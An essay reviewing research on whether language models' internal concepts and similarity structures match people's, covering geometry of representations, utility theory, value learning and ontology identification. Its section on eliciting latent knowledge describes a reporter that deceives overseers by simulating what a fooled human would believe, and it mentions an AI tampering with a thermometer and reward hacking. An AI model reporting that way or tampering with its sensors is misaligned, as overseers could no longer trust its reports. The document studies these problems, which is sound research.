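If a model uses distances along a surface, moving its activations along that surface should change its behaviour in an orderly way. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the activations from all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through these averages. They fitted another curve through the model's output probabilities, which they treated as its behaviour.

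The distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* was ‖√*p* − √*q*‖/√2. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no answer is possible under both. The table shows how well distances between activations correlated with distances along the behaviour curve.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight through activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
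| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The highest correlations, those for letters and ages, add little to the fact that the order is the same. Wurgaft and colleagues used the known order of the letters to fit both curves, and the distance between two letters along a curve is the sum of the steps between them. Suppose the 26 letters were spaced 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on along one curve, and 2, 1, 2, 1 along the other. Every step would differ by a factor of two, but the distances would still correlate at about 0.997.

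The steering experiments are better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activations with a sequence of activations leading from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in between. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that weren't adjacent, and words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day. By their measure, the straight line took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal behaviour.

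They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the behaviour curve. For weekdays, the resulting path explained 77 percent of the variation in the activation curve, compared with 42 percent for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47 and 24 percent.

These results compare a model with its own behaviour, not with people. A model's activations could match its behaviour perfectly even if its concept were quite unlike ours. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position is a point on a line, but the network's activations formed a loop because it represented the wall at one end and the goal near the other in similar ways. Distances along the activation and behaviour curves still correlated at 0.99. In this case, though, the researchers had calculated the "behaviour" from the same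 activations, so some agreement was inevitable.

They haven't yet tested concepts such as refusal, flattery or persuasion, which don't appear directly in the next word. Other studies suggest that the shape of the surface matters more for some concepts than for others. *PersonaManifold* (2026) studied the personas that language models adopt, and used distances between their representations to predict which personas would behave alike. Distances along the surface improved its main score by 5 to 6 percentage points over straight-line distances. The gain was 11 to 12 percent for pairs where the two distances differed most, and only about 1 percent where the surface was nearly flat. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found some curvature in the representation of emotions, but not enough to make straight-line distances useless.

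### Comparing the distances with people's

These studies did not compare models with people, but Singh and Chopra (2026) did in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*. They gave open language models short descriptions of colours, musical pitches, tastes and emotions, and compared the distances between activations with human similarity data. They used RSA to compare only the rankings of the distances, and a Procrustes fit to compare two-dimensional maps.

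For taste, the Procrustes scores were high but the RSA scores were lower than in the other domains. The two could differ because the Procrustes fit used flat maps that had already lost much of the detail in the original distances, while RSA used those distances in full. The model seems to have the broad arrangement of tastes right but many individual comparisons wrong. A good fit between two flat maps is therefore not enough to establish a metric match, since two spaces with the same distances must also rank them the same way.

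The result also depended on which layer Singh and Chopra examined. The human-like arrangement of colours was weak in the early layers, clearest in the middle ones and weaker again near the end, while the arrangement of emotions lasted into later layers. A model may therefore have several metrics for the same concept, so anyone claiming that it matches people needs to specify the layer.

### Whether people have a single metric

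People may not have a single metric either. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human similarity judgments violate the rules that define a metric. He asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed for the second group. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the reverse. For example, they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

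The effect also appeared in a task without ratings. Participants saw two letters in quick succession on a noisy screen and said whether they were the same. In some pairs, one letter contained the other, as E contains F. Participants mistook the simpler letter for the fuller one 17.1 percent of the time when the fuller letter was the standard, and the fuller letter for the simpler one 12.4 percent of the time when the simpler letter was the standard.

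Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of positions in a space. If *A* and *B* are the features of *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

The three terms stand for the features that *a* and *b* share, those that only *a* has and those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People focus on the subject of a comparison, so α is larger than β. Suppose the features shared by a jeer and a slap have a prominence of 5, those only the jeer has have a prominence of 2, and those only the slap has have a prominence of 6. If θ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the similarity of a jeer to a slap is 5 − 1 − 1.2 = 2.8, but the similarity of a slap to a jeer is 5 − 3 − 0.4 = 1.6.

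He also doubted the triangle inequality. Jamaica was like Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was like Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia weren't alike at all. He conceded that such examples don't refute the rule. Ratings of difference have no natural zero, and adding a large enough constant to all of them always restores the inequality. For instance, differences of 2, 2 and 9 break the rule, but adding 5 to each gives 7, 7 and 14, which satisfy it.

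The effect of context is harder to explain away. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. Some of this may be vote-splitting, since Norway is more likely than Poland to take votes from Sweden. But if the similarities themselves changed, as Tversky believed, the problem affects order matches too, because Sweden and Hungary swapped places in the ranking of distances from Austria.

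The wording of the question also affects similarity judgments. In another experiment, 67 percent of one group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal when asked which pair was more similar. When a second group was asked which pair was more different, 70 percent also chose the two Germanys. Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity than when judging difference. A dissimilarity matrix based on one question could therefore differ from one based on the other.

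The evidence that similarity judgments are asymmetric is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend Tversky's work but couldn't reproduce the asymmetry in ratings. When 84 students rated pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, the average for animals was 4.88 in both directions, and the average for countries was 5.48 in the expected direction and 5.39 in the other. Ratings were asymmetric only when the same people judged each pair both ways, and Aguilar and Medin concluded that asymmetries arise only under narrow conditions. Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

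Defenders of geometric models can also separate similarity from bias. If people tend to answer with a prominent item regardless of what they are comparing, their responses will be asymmetric even if the underlying distances are symmetric. Averaging the responses for the two directions of comparison gives a symmetric table, but it discards any asymmetry that is part of the concept.

The best reply to the problem of context is to specify the context. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argue in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that similarity is useful only if we can say in what respects two things are alike. On this view, people have many metrics, one for each question and setting. A slap might be close to a shove in the harm it does but far from it in the contempt it shows. A model with only one of these metrics could match people in one setting and fail in another, so a test should give the model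 and people the same cases in several contexts.

Language models are sensitive to context too. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the experiment with countries and found that models' ratings depended on the order of each pair, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. A single table of distances between activations can't show this, because straight-line distance is the same in both directions. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) instead builds Tversky's formula into the network, so its similarities can differ with direction, as people's sometimes do.

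## What choosing and learning require of the match

To choose between outcomes that are certain and lie on one scale, an AI only needs to rank them as people do. Gambles, trade-offs and learning from a few examples require more. If people have no single metric, the tasks that need one will be the hardest to get right.

### Certain outcomes

Ann and Ben score the five acts differently but rank them identically, so they would agree on the least cruel act in any list drawn from the five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the general result. If someone can compare every pair in a finite set of options, and her preferences never go in a circle, we can number the options so that she always prefers the one with the higher number. Any other numbers in the same order work equally well. Economists call such numbers ordinal utilities.

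A system that must choose well from every possible list has to rank all the options correctly, because swapping any two leads to a wrong choice when only those two are available. If the list never changes, the system only has to rank the best option first. A system that searches a vast number of options also depends mostly on the top of its ranking, which is why theorems on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a goal) concentrate on errors there.

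Neither a topological match nor a metric match is enough even for this simple task, because either may leave the scale reversed, like Carol's.

Sometimes there is no human ranking for an AI to match. Some philosophers argue that people may compare two cars by speed, the second and a third by safety, and the first and third by beauty, so their preferences could be circular. People may also be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. If an AI has to choose in such cases, matching human concepts won't determine which option it should pick.

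### Gambles

Suppose a patient could make no recovery, a partial recovery or a full recovery. People value these outcomes at 0, 0.6 and 1, while a model values them at 0, 0.3 and 1. One treatment guarantees a partial recovery. Another gives an even chance of a full recovery or none, which both value at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. People choose the certain partial recovery because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The model ranks the three outcomes in the same order as people do, but it chooses the gamble because 0.3 is less than 0.5.

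The model and people disagree whenever the chance of a full recovery is between 30 and 60 percent. The mistake is worst near the bottom of that range, where the model gives up an outcome that people value at 0.6 for a gamble they value at little more than 0.3.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to find such numbers from people's choices. They looked for the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that a person considers as good as the middle outcome. Someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed partial recovery and a 60 percent chance of a full one values the partial recovery at 0.6.

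In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed when this method works. Write {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*C*} for a gamble that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise. The person's preferences must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *C* is at least as good as *B*, then *C* is at least as good as *A*.
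- Continuity: if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some probability *p* makes {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*C*} exactly as good as *B*.
- Independence: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, then {*pB*, (1 − *p*)*C*} is at least as good as {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*C*}, whatever *C* and *p* are.

Her preferences meet these conditions if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome *O* a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

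*EU* = Σ *p*ₖ*u*(*O*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of outcome *O*ₖ. Any other function that represents her preferences in this way has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, so *u* is an interval scale with a fixed direction. A model that maximises expected utility therefore agrees with her about every gamble only if its values for the outcomes match hers in metric and direction.

*Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out that one number per outcome therefore encodes preferences over uncountably many gambles. So one wrong number, such as 0.3 for a partial recovery, leads to wrong choices about infinitely many of them. As in the ordinal embedding theorems, a rich enough ranking fixes distances, but here people rank gambles.

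These distances are differences in desirability, which a comparison of representation spaces may not measure. A broken leg and a burglary might be equally undesirable but have little else in common. A high RSA score against people's similarity judgments is therefore weak evidence that a model would choose between gambles as they do.

Some people's choices don't fit any such scale. The economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, they choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also choose a 33 percent chance of $2,500 over a 34 percent chance of $2,400. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.34*u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33*u*($2,500), and the second implies the reverse.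 A model that maximises expected utility therefore can't agree with these people on both choices, whatever values it assigns to the prizes.

Continuity is also open to dispute. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note, at a tiny risk of being killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists aversion to risk and goods that people can't compare among four major challenges to expected utility, each of which has led to rival theories. If one of these theories describes people better, a model would have to match their attitude to risk as well as their values.

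Even a perfect match with each person doesn't let a system compare how much different people would gain. Two patients may both value a partial recovery at 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, but one patient's scale may run from torment to delight and the other's from bad to slightly less bad. They would make identical choices between gambles, so their choices can't show which of them would gain more from the last dose of a drug.

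### Trading one value against another

Trading off values requires more than a ranking on each one, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose people score remarks for kindness and honesty and add the two scores. They prefer a remark that scores 9 for kindness and 4 for honesty (13 in total) to one that scores 6 for both (12 in total). Now suppose a model replaces each kindness score *k* with 3√*k* and leaves the honesty scores alone. The order on each scale is unchanged, and the model agrees with people on kindness scores of 0 and 9. But it gives the first remark 9 + 4 = 13 and the second 7.35 + 6 = 13.35, so it prefers the second.

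A separate metric match on each scale doesn't solve the problem. If the model kept people's kindness scores but doubled their honesty scores, the distances on each scale would still match people's up to a choice of unit. But the first remark would get 9 + 8 = 17 and the second 6 + 12 = 18, so the model would still make the wrong choice, because it would count one point of honesty as much as two points of kindness.

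Adding 5 to every kindness score, on the other hand, raises both totals by 5 and changes nothing. So the two scales must share a unit, but each can have its own zero. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, credit this result to Debreu in 1960 and, independently, to Luce and Tukey in 1964. If adding the scales ψ₁ and ψ₂ reproduces someone's choices, any other pair of scales that does so has the form

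ψ₁′ = *r*ψ₁ + *s*₁ and ψ₂′ = *r*ψ₂ + *s*₂

The positive number *r* is the same in both equations, while *s*₁ and *s*₂ can differ.

Such scales exist only if the person ranks levels of kindness in the same order whatever the level of honesty, and vice versa. Her choices must also meet the Thomsen condition, which concerns how even trades combine. Suppose (8, 3) stands for a remark with kindness 8 and honesty 3. If she is indifferent between (8, 3) and (6, 5), and also between (6, 2) and (5, 3), she must be indifferent between (8, 2) and (5, 5). Together with some technical assumptions, these two conditions are enough to guarantee that the scales exist.

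They also cover someone who multiplies positive scores instead of adding them, because taking logarithms turns the products into sums. They don't cover someone who thinks warmth improves an honest remark but makes a lie worse, because no two scales, added together, could reproduce all of this person's choices.

Asking about even trades is a good way to test a model. People who add the scores will always give up one point of honesty for one point of kindness. The model that uses 3√*k* would give up that point for a rise in kindness from 0 to 0.11, but near the top of the scale it would require a rise from 7.1 to 9. A test that only ranked remarks by kindness would not reveal this difference. With a small set of options, several different pairs of scales may fit the same choices, and *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite set has only one solution.

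### Why few examples need distances

Nobody can teach a system the value of every case, so it has to generalise from the cases it has seen. With unlimited examples, a topological match, which keeps neighbouring cases together, would be enough. If the value people assign changes gradually from case to case, it also changes gradually in the system's space, and a flexible system can eventually learn it, however stretched that space is. But if a model merges two cases that people value differently, no number of examples can teach it to tell them apart.

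When examples are scarce, distances matter too. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, study a learner that predicts a value as a weighted sum of activations. It chooses the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The penalty λ discourages large weights. For any positive λ, two spaces adjusted to have the same centre and overall size provably lead to the same predictions for every possible value only if one is a rotation or reflection of the other, which amounts to a metric match. If λ is 0, the spaces can be related by any linear map that loses no information.

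Stretching an axis shows why the penalty matters so much. Suppose a case's value is its position on one axis, the positions have a variance of 1, and λ is 1. The learner's predictions are then half the true values, because the penalty keeps the weight small. If the model doubles that axis, a smaller weight has the same effect, so the predictions rise to 80 percent of the true values. Without the penalty, both learners would predict the values exactly.

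A learner with plenty of examples can use a tiny penalty, so it has little need for a metric match. With few examples, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the penalty determines which set the learner picks. The learner's distances then affect its conclusions about new cases.

The requirement is strict because it covers every possible value, including ones that nobody holds. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) instead considers the average over random, uncorrelated values. The average squared difference between two learners' predictions then equals the squared distance between their tables of similarities, after suitable normalisation. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the learners will agree closely on average, but they can also agree when that distance is large. Human values aren't random,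 so a mismatch may do no harm if it affects only distinctions that our values ignore.

### An early test with pictures

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments by 1,200 people. They also measured how well each model learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples per category. The models that matched people's judgments most closely learned best, but those that matched least closely did better than those in the middle.

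Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shape by treating a lesson as a series of triplet answers sent down a noisy line. If teacher and student disagree on a fraction ε of triplets, the number of answers needed is proportional to

1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε))

The student needs 1.9 times as many answers with 10 percent disagreement as with none, and 8.4 times as many with 30 percent. At 50 percent the answers are useless, and above that the student can do better by reversing every answer.

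This explains a dip at 50 percent disagreement, but the experiments measured how far each model was from the average model. The explanation fits the results only if the average model disagreed with people on about half of the triplets. Another possibility is that some models learn well from few examples by using distinctions that people don't. The BEiT family of models agreed very little with people but learned new categories well.

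The study also partly tested whether the sizes of similarities matter or only their order. Sucholutsky and Griffiths scored each model's agreement with people by triplets, by rank correlation and by ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the only one that uses the sizes of similarities. They concluded that ordinary correlation seemed to predict performance best, so the sizes of people's ratings contain useful information.

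Their results for unusual pictures are less clear. They correlated each model's accuracy with how far its agreement score was from the average. For photographs that fool most classifiers, the correlation was 0.24 with Pearson scores, 0.16 with triplets and 0.15 with rank correlation. For paintings, toys and other renditions, it was 0.18 with triplets and 0.17 with Pearson scores. The advantage of metric information therefore seems to depend on the task, and none of these tasks involved values.

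### Learning ten human values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested values directly in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024). They imagine a robot that steals some sweets and receives a penalty. People would want it to conclude that it shouldn't steal other things either, without having to try each theft.

Their argument uses Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts the value of a new case from its similarity to known ones. The prediction is

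**ŷ** = **K**\*ᵀ **K**⁻¹ **y**

Here **y** lists the values of the taught acts, **K** is the table of similarities among those acts, and **K**\* is the table of similarities between taught and new acts. Suppose there are two taught acts with a similarity of *r* to each other, and one new act with a similarity of *c* to both. If each act's similarity to itself is 1, the formula becomes

*ŷ* = *c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *r*)

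Suppose people rate stealing sweets at −1 and stealing a bicycle at −2, the similarity between these two acts is *r* = 0.5, and stealing a purse has a similarity of *c* = 0.6 to both. A learner with the same similarities predicts 0.6 × (−3) / 1.5 = −1.2 for the purse. A learner that puts *c* at 0.2 instead predicts −0.4, a difference of 0.8. A learner with the right *c* that puts *r* at 0.1, also 0.4 too low, predicts −1.64, a difference of only 0.44. Wynn and colleagues extend this to more acts under simplifying assumptions and conclude that errors in the similarities between taught and new acts do more harm than equal errors among the taught acts.

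They then wrote short descriptions of 50 acts, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of acts were, and another 200 rated the acts on ten qualities (20 people per quality). The researchers also obtained similarity tables from 20 language models and scored each by its rank correlation with the human table. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 scoring highest.

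A simple learner used each table as its fixed representation. For 1,000 steps, it chose from random selections drawn from 25 of the acts and received approximately the average human rating of its choice, from 0 to 100. It then chose among the other 25 acts without feedback. The next table shows how closely each model's rank-correlation score predicted its average rating on these new acts. The columns differ in which pairs of acts the score includes.

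| Quality | All pairs | Taught acts only | Taught with new acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 0.610 | 0.526 | 0.771 |
| Morality | 0.631 | 0.497 | 0.770 |
| Loyalty | 0.598 | 0.446 | 0.747 |
| Social status | 0.550 | 0.418 | 0.732 |
| Compassion | 0.533 | 0.537 | 0.691 |
| Popularity | 0.453 | 0.403 | 0.623 |
| Honesty | 0.405 | 0.347 | 0.601 |
| Fairness | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.573 |
| Enjoyability | 0.225 | 0.274 | 0.496 |
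| Difficulty | −0.241 | −0.475 | −0.063 |

For nine of the ten qualities, models that matched people more closely tended to make better choices, and the similarities between taught and new acts were the best predictor, as the theory implies. But the *p*-values overstate the certainty of these results. Wynn and colleagues report values below 0.0001 for correlations as weak as 0.13, which is impossible with only 20 models, so they must have counted repeated runs of the same model as separate evidence.

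Difficulty was the exception, with negative correlations and an effect on new acts that Wynn and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities for a shared representation to help. It is also possible that people largely ignore difficulty when they judge how similar two acts are. If so, even a model that closely matched human similarity judgments would have the wrong similarities for this task.

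A control experiment makes that explanation more plausible. Wynn and colleagues invented a "value" equal to the number of characters in an act's description, and built a table of similarities based on that length. During training, the length table averaged 80 at learning the invented value, compared with 70 for the human table. For morality, the human table averaged 80 and the length table 44. So a human-like representation helps in learning values that vary with the similarities people notice.

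The comparison of 20 models can't by itself show that a closer match causes better learning, because more capable models may both match humans more closely and learn better. Wynn and colleagues therefore also moved each model's similarities gradually towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. This is better evidence of cause, though the adjustment changed the ranking and the sizes of the similarities together.

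For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, models that matched people more closely chose slightly more acts during training that people rated below 50, even though the average rating of their acts was higher. Wynn and colleagues found that these models chose more acts rated just under 50 but far fewer rated near 0. Counting the acts below 50 treats them all as equally bad, while an average also reflects how bad each one is.

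The match mattered much less when nine chat models played the game themselves, with the acts and past rewards given as text. Most averaged fewer than one immoral act per run, and the correlation between their match with people and their average reward was only 0.1. The models had presumably already learned the moral judgments in training, so they had little left to learn from the game. Learning a user's personal preferences would be a harder test.

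### Ranks and sizes in the same experiment

Wynn and colleagues scored models by rank correlation because different tables of similarities may use different scales. But the learner used the similarities themselves, so two tables with the same ranking can lead to different choices. Suppose people rate two taught acts at 1 each, and the acts have a similarity of 0 to each other. The learner's prediction for a new act is then the sum of its similarities to the two. An act with similarities of 0.6 and 0.6 gets 1.2, and one with 0.9 and 0.2 gets 1.1, so the learner prefers the first. If a second table has 0.5 in place of each 0.6, the ranking of the similarities is the same, but the first act gets 1.0 and the learner prefers the other.

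Now suppose a model squares every similarity. The similarities stay in the same order, so their rank correlation with people's is a perfect 1. But the first act now gets 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 and the second gets 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, so the learner prefers the second.

The experiment therefore shows that similarities affect the learning of values, but not which grade of match the learner needs. Researchers could test this by stretching the human similarities without changing their order and checking whether the learner does worse. They could also score models by a metric measure. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses one such measure, Procrustes distance, to compare the arrangement of ten values in people and in language models.

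Newer experiments on learning from few examples don't separate the grades either. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) compares image networks layer by layer, including networks trained with SimSiam and SimCLR, two methods that need no labels. In the deeper layers, the SimSiam network learned less accurately from a few pictures than the SimCLR network and also matched human categories less well. Both results may have been lower simply because SimSiam's deeper layers had lost information.

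*Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) changed the representations deliberately. A robot controller learned 16 simulated tasks from 50 demonstrations of each. Matching its internal representation to that of a second network raised its success rate from 31.6 to 36.2 percent. Matching in finer detail helped more, with a gain of 4.3 percentage points from matching small patches of the image throughout training and 1.3 from matching whole images. But the controller was matched to another network, not to people, so the result is not direct evidence about human concepts.

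A system might also learn values without relying on similarity. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people care about far more than their actions reveal, and that an AI should infer some of their values from others. For example, someone who wants to keep her house dry will value both a tarpaulin and a roofer's phone number, which have little in common. A system that knew her reason could predict both from a single example. It would need to match her understanding of what leads to what, which a table of similarities may not capture.

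### Tasks and grades

The table lists the minimum each task requires for a system to choose or learn as people would. The entry for learning from few examples is the least certain because it rests on theory about particular kinds of learner.

| Task | What must match | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several certain outcomes on one scale | The ranking of the outcomes | A topological or metric match that may be upside down |
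| Choosing between gambles | An interval scale of desirability, the right way up | A shared ranking of outcomes |
| Trading one value against another | An interval scale for each value, with a shared unit | A separate metric match on each scale |
| Learning a value from unlimited examples | The topology of the cases | A concept that merges cases people value differently |
| Learning a value from few examples | Probably the sizes of the similarities that matter to that value | A perfect rank correlation between similarities |
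| Weighing one person's gain against another's | A common unit between people | A perfect match with each person separately |

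## Finding which model concept answers to which human concept

We can compare order, topology or distance between a person and a model only if we know which items in one correspond to which in the other. Matching single cases is easy, because we can give both the same text. Matching concepts is harder, because no part of a model comes labelled "cruelty", and several model concepts may fit the labels people have given to some cases but differ on cases nobody has labelled. Finding the model concept that corresponds to a given human concept is the problem of ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world.

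### When a goal refers to things that no longer exist

Suppose programmers tell an AI to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The AI then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal now refers to things that may not appear in its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

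The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning whatever the AI believes about physics. But we care about the room's temperature, not the thermometer's reading, and an AI with such a goal might tamper with the thermometer. So de Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new ontology. If *U* gives a value to each state in the old ontology, and φ maps each new state to its old counterpart, the value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). When a new state has no single counterpart, φ assigns probabilities to several old states.

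A good φ lets us use either ontology in place of the other. If we translate a state from the new ontology into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, we should get nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new ontology. Both ontologies should also predict the same sensor readings.

In the paper's example, an AI wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, then discovers that there are five. A search program found a mapping φ that matches the first two new locations with the first two old ones and the last two with the last two, and divides the middle one almost equally between the old second and third. The AI still wants to stand at the right-hand end, because no other location in the new corridor has any value. If the goal had been the third of the four locations, the fourth of the five would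 now have the full value and the middle one about half.

A corridor looks the same from either end, so the program can't tell the ends apart by shape alone. It matches them correctly because the actions "left" and "right", and the sensor readings at the two ends, keep their meaning in both ontologies. If the program could reinterpret those too, a mirror image would fit just as well, and the AI might walk to the wrong end. The method therefore relies on some fixed meanings as well as on structure. It is also too slow for large ontologies, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc.

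### The diamond in the vault

The same problem arises between a model's ontology and ours. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault would show after each possible plan. People watch the forecasts and choose the plan that looks best. But under some plans, a thief might replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would still look fine.

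The predictor must represent the theft somehow, or it couldn't forecast the video correctly. So the developers add a reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
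- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the video would fool people, in which case only the direct translator reports the theft. Training can't distinguish between them, because people can't correctly label the cases that would fool them. If people mislabel some of the other cases too, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

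This matters for all three grades of match, because researchers usually measure them against human judgments. A model might have one concept that depends on what happened to a dog and another that depends on what a reader of the police report would think happened. When police reports are accurate, both concepts rank cases of cruelty the same way and put them the same distance apart. The second would match people's judgments perfectly even when a report was false, but we would want an AI to act on the first.

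A direct translator doesn't need a single model concept for each human one. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might record what is at every point in space. The translator can check each point to find the diamond, then see which of the person's categories its location falls under.

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would reliably produce the translator, and for a counterexample to each. Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who plans a fake theft can label it correctly even if it would fool an observer, but a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer would also get those cases right, so those labels would not rule it out. People could also adopt the most accurate model of the world that a computer can find, but in the worst case that model might contain nothing they recognise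 as a diamond.

Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator needs a full model of how humans understand the world, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping grows with the predictor. If the predictor describes everything in terms of physical fields, even counting the people in a room may take a very long translation, while the simulator stays the same size.

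Developers could instead penalise reporters that depend on the finished video, because an honest reporter can use earlier steps in the predictor's calculation. This fails if a robber tampers with the camera first, and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the robber controls the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A dishonest reporter can therefore answer from an earlier step than an honest one. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video.

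These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. The arguments show that agreement with human labels, however many there are, is not enough to identify a concept if people can't label the cases that matter. They leave open how likely human simulators are, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that simple training would often produce an honest reporter.

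### Matching concepts without labels

If labels can't show which concepts match, the relations among concepts might. Rabbits appear with grass and foxes in both photographs and writing, so a system that learned from the two separately might work out which pictures go with the word "rabbit". Roads and Love tested this idea in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), using spaces built from text, images and sounds. They tried many ways of pairing the concepts in two spaces and scored each pairing by representational similarity analysis, using rank correlation.

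More accurate pairings tended to get higher scores, and the tendency grew with the number of concepts. For text and images, the correlation between a pairing's accuracy and its score was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. With few concepts, a wrong pairing often scored higher than the right one by chance. Adding a third space helped, especially for small sets. Choosing words that children learn early also helped, perhaps because those words have more distinctive relations.

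This is encouraging, but scoring a pairing is easier than finding the right one, because thirty concepts can be paired in about 2.7 × 10³² ways. Most of the spaces also relied on human annotations, so people had already divided the pictures into the same concepts as the words, and a model might divide the world differently.

The method most easily misses confusions between similar concepts, and these may also be the errors that matter for values. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, reduced the score by only 0.16 percent on average, compared with 1.31 percent for swapping a fruit with a bird or a musical instrument. Confusing cruelty with strictness would probably be more like a swap within a group.

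Matching concepts is easier when a few pairs are already known. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study by Aho and colleagues in which a program had to match two new words with two new pictures. The program was right about 80 percent of the time when given 21 known pairs, and about 90 percent when given 83. The paper also describes a study in which Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs and still put 51.1 percent of pictures into the right one of ten categories.

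### People, GPT-4 and 93 colours

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of a person's concepts against a model's in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness to rate how different pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do the same from the codes that web pages use for colours.

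They then removed the labels and let an algorithm pair the colours. Let *D* be the people's table of differences and *D*′ the model's. The algorithm looks for numbers Γ*ᵢₖ*, which say how strongly colour *i* in the first table goes with colour *k* in the second, that minimise

Σ (*Dᵢⱼ* − *D*′*ₖₗ*)² Γ*ᵢₖ*Γ*ⱼₗ*

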